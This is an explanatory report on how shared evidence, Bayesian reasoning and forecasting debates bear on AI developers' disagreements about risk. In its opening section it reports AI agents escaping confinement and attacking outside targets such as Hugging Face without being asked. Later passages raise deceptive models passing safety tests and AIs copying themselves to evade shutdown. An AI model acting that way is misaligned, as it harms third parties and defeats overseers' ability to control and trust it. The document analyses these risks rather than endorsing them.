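# Can Shared Evidence Resolve AI Developers' Disagreements About Risk?

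## What AI developers disagree about, and five kinds of disagreement

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known in the West, and Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek are among their Chinese counterparts. The people who run these companies disagree in public about how dangerous their models are or will become, and about what to do. Some of that disagreement is about facts that tests and incident records could settle. The rest has other causes, including differences in what people value and what they stand to gain. People who propose a joint scientific assessment of AI risk hope that evidence everyone can see and check would narrow the dispute. How much it could narrow the dispute depends on the kinds of disagreement involved.

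In the summer and autumn of 2026, the leaders of AI companies split over whether AI progress should slow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that he had been viscerally affected by a security incident in which an AI agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, escaped confinement and hacked another AI company. Semafor reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed a petition, signed by 1,224 AI workers, for regulation to pace development, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected to a discourse "so filled with doom". The same month, in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis proposed a US standards body that could coordinate a slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Elon Musk, who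 heads xAI, agreed within hours, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Altman also supported slower development, while Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). At the end of November, Amodei (2026) added an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

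Most of the Western companies have also published a safety framework, a policy that names the capabilities a developer treats as dangerous and commits it to certain steps when a model has them. The developer picks a threat, such as biological weapons, and sets a threshold, the level of capability at which a model would make that threat much worse. It tests its models against the threshold and holds back any that reach it until safeguards are in place. OpenAI's threshold for biology, for example, is a model that gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological threat. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, counted twelve developers with a framework, including the chip supplier Nvidia, which also publishes models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions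 under which they would halt development. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risk, found in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published no framework by the summer of 2026. It criticised Z.ai for deferring entirely to government guidance.

The table below gives a dated position for each of seven companies. Z.ai's comes from remarks by its chief executive, Zhang Peng, reported in Free Malaysia Today's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* (2025), which uses the company's other name, Zhipu. Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses human intelligence.

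| Developer | Statement | Position on risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, 30 November 2026 | The size of the risk depends on developers' choices, and the right choices can make it very small. Progress must slow, but a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. | Amodei |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, September 2026 | Progress will stay rapid but should be slower than it could be, and the safety gained is worth the cost. | ABC News |
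| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, 14 July 2026 | Today's AI-driven cyber risks are warning shots. Within 18 months, freely available models could pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. | Axios |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, July 2026 | The public debate is too gloomy, and a few institutions should not keep superintelligence to themselves. | Semafor |
| xAI | Elon Musk, 12 September 2026 | "Dario is right", in reply to Amodei's call for slower progress. | Global Times |
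| Nvidia | Company risk framework, as of December 2025 | The risks to assess are cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination. A model's risk depends on its capabilities, its intended use and its autonomy. | METR |
| Z.ai | Zhang Peng, 30 September 2025 | Superintelligence may arrive by 2030, but is likely to surpass people only in some respects. | Free Malaysia Today |

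Some of these statements carry much more weight than others. Musk's is a three-word reply on social media, Nvidia's is a company policy, and Zhang spoke before the events of 2026. None of the seven includes a probability, so Amodei and Zuckerberg might agree on how great the danger is but disagree about the downsides of a slowdown, or they might estimate the danger very differently. Musk and Amodei might want the same policy for unrelated reasons. Finding out what divides any two of them requires knowing the reasons for their positions.

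### Five kinds of disagreement

Some disputes are about facts, and a measurement can end them. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 and planned to let anyone download its trained parameters. People could reasonably have argued about whether K3 matched the best American models at hacking. The British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI tested it, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed significantly below the most recent leading models. The result is preliminary, but it gives anyone who expected parity, or based a policy on it, a specific reason to reconsider.

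Other disputes come from priors, the probabilities people give a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. Two people with different priors can study the same evidence, revise their probabilities correctly using Bayes' rule, and still disagree. In the incident that troubled Altman, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend), could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. He grants that it is easy to dismiss the episode as one company's failure. Readers who agree on everything in the incident logs can still disagree about his forecast. It will probably seem natural to someone who already expected capable agents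 to pursue their goals ruthlessly, while someone who expects engineers to fix such faults as products mature will probably see the incident as one more fault to fix.

People who agree about what will happen can still disagree because they hold different values. In a POLITICO interview, summarised in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), Altman said society should accept limited and understandable harms, but never a catastrophe, in return for the benefits of AI and for people's freedom and autonomy. He also said it was unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out its benefits, and called this his deepest difference with Anthropic. That is a rival's description, and Amodei's own essays ask for government rules and outside evaluators, not a monopoly. But there is still a real choice between protecting autonomy and preventing misuse. Someone who prizes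 autonomy will tolerate more misuse to preserve it, and no experiment can show that they are wrong to do so.

Commercial incentives differ from beliefs, but they can distort them. An executive whose company would lose billions from a delay may sincerely come to find the case for delay weak. Incentives can also change what a company does without changing what anyone there believes. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models neared agreed danger lines, and that some now made the pledge depend on what competitors did. A company could do this without concluding that its models had become safer.

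Outsiders can't easily tell whether incentives have distorted a developer's beliefs or changed its actions, and critics on every side accuse their opponents of self-interest. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attributed the September calls for a slowdown to a wish to maintain market dominance, and pointed out that the same companies were still expanding their computing power and preparing to sell shares. Such a motive would be a reason to check Amodei's claims more carefully, but it would not affect whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

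The last kind of disagreement is about standards of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before someone acts and which side has to supply it. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes a forum in Hong Kong where Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, argued that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Neither man speaks for a developer, but their position contrasts clearly with that of Amodei, who is willing to slow down because of a forecast. One person can also apply different standards to different measures. Hassabis proposed his standards body in July. By October, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), he was telling the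 Wall Street Journal that regulating something nobody fully understands is a mistake, because bad rules do more harm than missing ones. He apparently holds a voluntary testing scheme to a lower standard of proof than a statute.

### A test for telling them apart

Most disputes mix several of these kinds. One way to separate them is to ask whether the two sides would still disagree if both knew the answer to a specific factual question. Knowing the answer would end the argument over Kimi K3's hacking ability, but some arguments would continue whatever the answer was, and others would end only for certain answers.

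Altman, for example, does not want governments to require licences for models a generation or two behind the frontier, even if some bad things happen as a result. Suppose he and a supporter of licensing both learned how much damage such models would do over the next year. If the damage turned out to be moderate, they would still disagree, because Altman already accepts moderate damage in exchange for broad access. If it turned out to be catastrophic, he would have reason to support restriction under his own rule against catastrophe. So they disagree about values if the damage is moderate, but whether it would be catastrophic is a factual question whose answer could change Altman's position. A study that could rule out catastrophe would be useful to both of them, even though they would still disagree about licensing.

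Evidence can settle a disagreement only if the question is precise enough to have an answer, and "Is AI dangerous?" is not. Zhang said superintelligence was too vague a concept to pin to a timeline, in remarks that also appear in The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*. Two executives who argue about when it will arrive may simply be using the word differently. Hassabis is more precise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities and expects within two to three years. According to 程, he has also proposed testing for it by giving a system only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and seeing whether it derives Einstein's 1905 results unprompted. Some may object to this definition, but people who accept it could at least find out who was right.

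Sometimes the answer would end the dispute, but nobody can get it yet. Both sides are then relying on their priors, and the practical question is whether any evidence available before the event could change their minds. If the two sides would still disagree after getting the answer, the cause is values, incentives or standards of proof. To help tell which, one can ask whether they would still disagree if neither had money at stake, or if they had agreed in advance how much evidence was enough.

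The test also depends on companies answering a hypothetical question honestly. A company may name a finding that would change its mind, then find fault with the method once a study produces that finding. A safety framework offers some protection because the company commits in writing before it knows the result. But the company can rewrite the framework, and the weakened pause pledges show how much that limits the protection.

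### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple rule from decision theory shows how people can agree about a danger and still act differently. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *H* the loss if it happens, and *c* the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. The precaution is worth taking when it costs less than that, which means when

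*p* > *c*/*H*.

Suppose two developers both put the probability at 5% and the loss at 100, in arbitrary units. Developer A puts the loss from delaying at 1, so its threshold is 1/100, or 1%, and it delays. Developer B puts the loss from the same delay at 20, so its threshold is 20% and it carries on, even though the two agree on every fact about the danger.

B may have reasons other than greed for seeing more harm in delay. Medical treatments might arrive later, or a rival country might gain ground. Delay might also concentrate power, which Altman lists alongside loss of control as one of the two ways AI could go wrong, and which Zuckerberg also objects to. Some of these harms can be measured, while others depend on value judgements.

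In this example, new evidence would end the developers' practical disagreement only if it moved their probability estimates below 1% or above 20%. If a study moved both developers from 5% to 10%, neither would change course. At 25% both would delay, and at 0.5% neither would. The evidence could bring about this agreement without changing how bad either developer thinks a delay would be.

Few precautions remove a danger completely. One that lowers its probability from *p* to *q* is worth taking when *p* − *q* > *c*/*H*. Amodei rejects the idea that AI risk is a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, which is a claim about *p* − *q*. A critic could accept his estimate of the danger but doubt that the extra time would help.

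The same formula explains much of what companies do under competition. Suppose a developer that delays alone lowers the probability only from 5% to 4.5%, because its rivals continue. The delay costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by 0.5, so it is not worthwhile. If all developers delay together and the probability falls to 1%, the expected loss falls by 4, which justifies a cost of 1 to each of them. A company that reasons this way will refuse to pause alone but support a joint pause, without changing its beliefs about the risk. The pause proposals of early 2026 followed this pattern. The Future of Life Institute noted that they would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at once on verifiable terms, with none committing to move first. Companies have even less incentive to delay when the loss falls mostly on outsiders. If only 10 of the 100 units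 would fall on the company itself, a purely self-interested firm facing a cost of 1 has a threshold of 10%, so at 5% it does nothing.

Anthropic has since taken some precautions on its own. According to Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. The gap between 14 days and 60 fits the arithmetic above, since a delay improves safety more when rivals delay too. It is harder to tell how much the voluntary delay hurts Anthropic, whose shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

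## When shared evidence brings people to agree, in theory

Probability theory shows how much shared evidence it would take to bring people with different priors together, and what else they would need to have in common. The starting point is Bayes' rule, which determines how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, is the same as odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In this form the rule is

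posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are a person's prior written as odds, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 should raise the person's confidence in the claim, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave it unchanged.

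Suppose a worried expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.12%, figures that come from an eight-week debate between the two camps. Both then learn of a finding that they consider ten times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't. The expert's odds rise from 0.25 to 2.5, a probability of 71%, and the sceptic's rise from about 0.0012 to 0.012, a probability of 1.2%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 70.

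The finding multiplies both people's odds by ten, so the expert's odds are still about 208 times the sceptic's. Any evidence whose meaning they agree on leaves this ratio unchanged. Their probabilities can still converge, because near 0 or 1 even a large ratio between odds makes only a small difference in probability.

| Likelihood ratio | Worried expert | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
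| 1/10 | 2.4% | 0.01% | 2 |
| 1 (no new evidence) | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 10 | 71% | 1.2% | 70 |
| 58 | 93.5% | 6.5% | 87 |
| 830 | 99.5% | 50% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 92% | 8 |

The sceptic needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 830 to reach even 50%. Weaker alarming evidence mostly makes the disagreement look larger, and the gap is widest at a ratio of about 58. Reassuring evidence can be much weaker and still bring the two together, since a ratio of 1/10 leaves them within about 2 points of each other. So evidence that both sides interpret the same way closes a gap only when it is strong enough to push both estimates near 0% or both near 100%.

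Several findings can combine to give a large ratio. Three findings that are each ten times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't have a combined ratio of 1,000, which would take the sceptic past 50%. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if the findings are independent. Ten tests of one model by one method are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings, because a flaw in the method would distort all ten tests.

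People may agree on what to do before they agree on how large the risk is. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 1%, only the expert favours it at first. The first finding raises the sceptic's estimate to 1.2%, so both then favour it.

### When people read the same event differently

So far the expert and the sceptic have agreed on the likelihood ratio, but developers often disagree about it. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and engineers catch it before it does much harm. Before the break-out, three developers each put the probability that such models are dangerous at 20%. The first thinks dangerous models are the main cause of break-outs. The second thinks all new software has faults of this kind. The third thinks a dangerous model would have escaped unnoticed, so a break-out that engineers catch suggests that the defences work.

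| Developer | Chance of such an incident if models are dangerous | Chance if they are not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| Second | 50% | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| Third | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 11% |

The three agreed completely before the incident and accept every fact about it, but it has moved them apart. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* gives the exact condition for two people to move apart in opposite directions like this. The likelihood ratio must be above 1 for the person who already found the claim more probable, and below 1 for the other. If they started with equal probabilities, the ratios need only fall on opposite sides of 1.

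Psychologists have often treated this kind of polarisation as proof of irrationality. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) disagree in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob see an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. They judge chess by the same standards, but Alice believes Smith is playing white and Bob believes Jones is. Alice therefore concludes that Smith is the better player, and Bob concludes that Jones is.

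Jern and colleagues proved that two people who agree about how the world produces the evidence can move apart only if a third fact of this kind also affects the evidence and they hold different beliefs about it. If the evidence depends on the disputed claim alone, they must move in the same direction, whatever their priors. In computer simulations with randomly chosen probabilities, between about 5% and 12% of cases with a suitable third fact produced divergence.

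Jern and colleagues applied the idea to a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper showed people two invented studies of the death penalty, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Supporters became more convinced that it worked, and opponents became more convinced that it did not. Jern and colleagues imagine a supporter who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime but thinks most experts probably believe the opposite. She also assumes that research is reliable when the expert consensus is right but no better than a coin toss when it is wrong, because researchers tend to find what they expect. Conflicting studies therefore suggest to her that the consensus is wrong and the death penalty works. With the probabilities in their example, her belief rises from 80% to about 88%, while that of an opponent with the opposite beliefs falls from 20% to about 12%.

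Nobody knows whether the people in the 1979 experiment reasoned like this, and Jern and colleagues say only that the results cannot rule it out. In their own experiment, 417 people diagnosed an imaginary patient from two contradictory tests. When Bayes' rule implied that the tests should strengthen the first diagnosis, more people became surer of it than in a control group. Among those whom the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% became surer, compared with 22% of the control group. Without that question, people still most often became less sure. The researchers describe these results as qualified support for their theory.

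AI developers easily meet the conditions for this kind of polarisation, because they disagree about many background facts, such as how quickly engineers fix faults and how often monitoring catches a misbehaving model. Jern and colleagues also discuss a 1991 study by Plous of a case that closely resembles a contained AI incident. Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same description of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Both groups became more certain of their original views about whether nuclear power was safe. Supporters may have expected breakdowns and seen the containment as a success, while opponents may have thought that any breakdown showed the plants were dangerous.

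If a third factor causes the polarisation, investigators may be able to study it directly. The three developers in the table could measure how often their monitoring catches agents instructed to misbehave. The result might bring their likelihood ratios closer together, so that the next incident would move their beliefs in the same direction. *Rational Irrationality*, a study of beliefs about climate change, similarly fits models of this kind to experimental data to help identify which factors drive polarisation.

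### When each side knows things the other does not

Developers also have private evidence, including unpublished test results and experience with unreleased models. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal, even if they rest on different private evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

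The two people do not have to reveal their evidence to agree. Aumann's illustration uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Each person secretly tosses it once. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, one announcement may not be enough, because three heads in four tosses also leads to 2/3. They then have to keep revising and announcing their figures until they match.

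The proof uses the fact that the average of identical numbers is that same number. Suppose it is common knowledge that the first person's probability is 2/3. Then her probability would be 2/3 under every version of her private evidence that the common knowledge allows. Someone with the same prior who had only the common knowledge would average over those versions and also arrive at 2/3. The same argument applies to the second person's probability. Because the two people share a prior, the common knowledge supports only one probability, and both of theirs must equal it.

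Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. In an example from Aumann, one person assigns a probability of 1/2 and the other 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. They can go on disagreeing because the second person is unsure whether the first knows his figure. Telling each other their figures would remove this doubt, provided they trust each other.

AI developers fail to fully meet any of these conditions. Their priors appear to differ, and they rarely state probabilities in public, so there are few to compare. They also have commercial reasons to doubt one another's sincerity. Differing priors are the most serious obstacle. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people with identical information should have identical probabilities, which would make differing priors a kind of mistake. Aumann notes that people who respect each other often disagree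 strongly. He treats this as evidence against Harsanyi's view, but not as conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning. He thinks it makes sense to reconcile probabilities when people are in effect exchanging information, but not when their priors differ innately.

The theorem still has some practical use for developers. In a passage that Econlib (2015) reproduces, the economists Cowen and Hanson point out that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. A company that cannot safely publish the details of a biological weapons test could still tell its rivals how much the result had changed its estimate of the risk. If two developers disclosed everything to each other and still disagreed, they would know that secret evidence was not the reason.

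### When the evidence never runs out

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who have different priors and watch the same endless stream of observations. If they agree about which events are possible, both can be certain that their predictions about the rest of the stream will become arbitrarily close. They may disagree greatly about how probable an event is, but neither may give zero probability to something the other considers possible. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions*, which includes a proof, contrasts this with Aumann's case, where the priors are the same and the evidence is private.

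The lecture includes a simulation of this. A sceptic expects a coin to land heads about 11% of the time and an optimist expects 89%. Both watch a coin whose true rate is 65%. After 600 tosses, their predictions for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. For a coin with a fixed bias, the guarantee of this convergence comes from a related theorem. They still disagree more on longer-range questions, as the largest difference between their probabilities for any event in the coin's future has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23.

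Developers probably come close to agreeing about what is possible, since even a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% has not ruled it out. Nielsen and Stewart warn that this condition is more demanding than it sounds. Two people who put the risk at zero and one in a million violate it, although their views are almost identical, while people at 1% and 99% can satisfy it. They also found that under a slightly weaker condition, a rational person must expect to end up either in consensus or polarised, without being sure which.

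The larger problem for developers is that they have too little relevant evidence. A coin has the same bias on every toss, but AI models change every few months, so evidence about one generation may be of little use in judging the next. Nobody can observe hundreds of AI catastrophes to find out how often they happen. Developers also have to decide what to do long before an endless stream of evidence could lead them to agree.

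Even an endless stream of shared evidence might not bring developers to agree. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the theorem as meaning that rational people who are not too opinionated will agree, given enough common data. This slightly overstates the theorem, which covers only predictions about future observations. Two developers could agree that 75% of future audits will find a problem and still disagree about whether the models are dangerous.

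*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows how disagreement can last forever even when people share evidence. In an example invented for this report, developer A is almost certain that audits will find problems 75% of the time if models are dangerous and 25% of the time if they are not. Developer B expects 70% and 30%. Each also allows a tiny chance that the audits do not track danger at all. A starts with a 2/3 probability that models are dangerous, and B starts with 1/3.

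After a very large number of audits, the rate of problems settles at 75%. A expected exactly this rate from dangerous models, so A becomes almost certain that the models are dangerous. B expected 70% or 30%, and with this much data can rule out both. B concludes that the audits do not track danger and returns to its original 1/3 probability that the models are dangerous. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has doubled. Whatever rate the audits had settled at, the gap would never have fallen below a third. Both developers could have predicted before the first audit that they would probably end up disagreeing, because each expected to learn the truth and expected the other not to.

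Acemoglu and colleagues proved that in any standard model where people are sure how to read the evidence, introducing some doubt, however small, can leave them with a lasting disagreement, depending on the form of the doubt. In one family of cases they studied, agreement survives when people consider large surprises extremely improbable, as with a normal bell curve, but fails when their doubts have fatter tails, meaning that they assign large surprises a higher probability.

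AI developers meet the condition for lasting disagreement, since they have much more than a tiny doubt about whether safety tests measure danger. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of weapons inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites in a country. The inspectors would probably conclude that the country has a secret nuclear weapons programme, but if they found residue everywhere they looked, they would start to suspect their instruments. Similarly, if every AI model failed a safety test, one developer might conclude that all models are dangerous and another that the test is broken.

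Their paper also shows that when the doubt is small enough, two people who would have agreed without it can expect their beliefs to stay very close for a long time before drifting apart. That may be enough for the practical decisions developers need to make.

### Why one question seldom settles a large disagreement

People trying to resolve a dispute often look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger issue. Bayes' rule limits how often a large disagreement can have a single decisive one. The limit comes from a principle that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, named in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Before looking at any evidence, a person's average expected belief afterwards must equal their belief now. For a claim *H* and a possible finding *E*,

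P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* given *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* given not *E*).

If someone expected next month's study to raise their estimate on average, they would already have grounds to raise it today. A person can think good news is very likely, but bad news would then have to change their estimate by a correspondingly larger amount.

Yudkowsky illustrates how people break this rule with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches. If a woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had kept her there. In the same way, someone who counts a failed AI safety test as evidence of danger cannot also count a passed test as evidence that the model is dangerous and hiding it. They can say that a pass is only weakly reassuring, because a deceptive model might pass too. Likewise, someone who sees every contained incident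 as proof of good defences should be slightly less confident in them after a period without incidents. Writing down in advance what each result would mean makes these mistakes harder to commit.

Under this rule, a sceptic at 0.12% must assign at most a 0.24% chance to future evidence raising their estimate to 50% or higher. A 1% chance would by itself add at least half a percentage point to their average future estimate, which would then exceed 0.12%. A sceptic who thought some study had a reasonable chance of changing their mind would therefore already have an estimate above 0.12%.

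Suppose researchers nevertheless designed an extraordinarily good study, with an 83% chance of an alarming result if the danger is real and a 0.1% chance if it is not. An alarming result would then have a likelihood ratio of 830. It would raise the worried expert's estimate of the danger's probability from 20% to 99.5%, and the sceptic's from 0.12% to 50%. But the expert sees only about a 17% chance of that result, and the sceptic only 0.2%. A reassuring result would lower the expert's estimate to about 4% and the sceptic's to 0.02%. The study could therefore bring the two much closer together, but probably by reassuring the expert.

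Real questions about AI seldom have answers this informative. An alarming result can have a likelihood ratio of 830 only if its probability is at most 1 in 830 when the danger is not real. Tests of AI models can produce alarming results for many innocent reasons, such as badly written instructions or an unrealistic scenario. A more typical finding might be two or three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Such a finding would raise the sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to between 0.24% and 0.36%. Large disagreements therefore tend to rest on many smaller questions, and settling any one of them usually closes only a small part of the gap.

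Both sides may still be glad to fund a joint study, because each expects it to change the other's mind, but the result would disappoint at least one of them. *Information Validates the Prior*, a paper in economic theory, proves that under certain conditions each person expects more informative evidence to bring the other's view closer to their own starting view. In the example above, the worried expert expects the study to raise the sceptic's probability from 0.12% to about 8% on average, while the sceptic expects it to lower the expert's from 20% to about 4%.

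### Real people are not Bayesians

An obvious objection is that nobody updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Aumann himself mentions biases that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented, and Tversky's suggestion that people may ignore information that is unpleasant or conflicts with what they already think. Many people in Jern and colleagues' diagnosis experiment also did not respond as the rule required.

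Dorst's more specific criticism, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, is that real beliefs often move in predictable directions, which the conservation rule forbids. People tend to sort themselves into like-minded groups, and their opinions then shift in ways they could have foreseen. Someone choosing between a job on an AI company's safety team and one on its sales team can probably guess how each would affect their views on AI risk. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that such shifts can still be rational, but he has to give up some standard Bayesian assumptions to defend this.

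The objection is a good reason not to use the theorems to predict how executives will behave. They are useful here because they show what shared evidence could achieve if everyone reasoned perfectly. Even two ideal reasoners with no commercial interests and complete access to each other's data could disagree forever about whether AI is dangerous if they started from different priors and were unsure how to interpret the tests. So when real developers still disagree after seeing the same report, their disagreement alone does not show that either is biased or dishonest.

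Real people sometimes reach agreement where ideal reasoners would not, because they defer to experts, trust their colleagues or get tired of arguing. A joint assessment might bring developers together in these ways, which could be useful if the people they defer to are right. But the developers would have changed their minds for reasons other than the evidence, and they might disagree again if they came to trust different people.

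## An eight-week debate between sceptics and worried experts

The worried expert's 20% and the sceptic's 0.12% in the examples above are the median forecasts of two real groups. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, brought the groups together for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work jointly to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A journal version, Rosenberg and Karger's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in Risk Analysis in 2025.

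In the institute's 2022 tournament, specialists and generalist forecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither side materially changed the other's views, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The two sides were also about equally accurate on the questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Critics objected that participants had hardly engaged with each other and that some sceptics had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk. The 2023 project therefore gave fewer people more time and more help.

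One group had eleven sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, and two were specialists. The other group had eleven AI safety and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. The organisers found them largely through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that paid for the project. The sceptics had already been through one long debate without changing their minds, so the project probably missed the people who are most easily persuaded by arguments. The organisers recruited forecasters and researchers, not the executives who decide what AI companies build, so we can learn little from the results about commercial incentives.

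Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median worried expert worked 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each met a member of the other group on a video call and had to summarise that person's views. Their main task was to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

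The groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or a world economy under $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Much of this small convergence was due to events outside the debate. Six worried experts lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how seriously governments and the public had begun to take AI risk after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. One lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason.

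The strict definition of catastrophe does not explain the gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the medians were still far apart, at 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the worried experts.

### Measuring a crux

A good crux needs a realistic chance of going either way, and the answer has to matter. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two requirements in a measure called value of information, which is the average amount that learning the answer would change one person's forecast. Write *C* for a "yes" to the crux question. Then

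value of information = P(*C*) × *D*(yes) + P(not *C*) × *D*(no),

where *D* is the distance between the person's old forecast of catastrophe, *p*, and the new one, *q*:

*D* = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The logarithms, here to base 10, give changes in small probabilities more weight than simple subtraction would.

Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will fall to 15.7%. The two distances are 0.00797 and 0.00266, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266, or about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would score 0.217. The question therefore scores about 2% of that, roughly the same as the best questions for the worried group.

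The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much closer the answer to a question would bring two people, on average. The best question by this measure was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. In 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried expert, this question was expected to narrow the disagreement more than any other. The figures below come from one typical pair, identified by names the researchers invented.

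| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A "yes" would widen the gap and a "no" would narrow it. To weight the two outcomes, the researchers used a 22% chance of a "yes", a compromise between Blake's and Yael's estimates. On average, the answer should then shrink the gap by about one percentage point, or about 5% on their logarithmic scale.

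Even this modest figure depends on whose estimate of the crux is right. If Yael's 31.5% is correct, the average gap stays at 22.7 points, as the conservation rule implies. If Blake's 15% is correct, the average gap falls to 20.9. So Blake can expect the evaluators' work to move Yael slightly towards Blake's view, while Yael expects no such shift on average.

### What would change each side's mind

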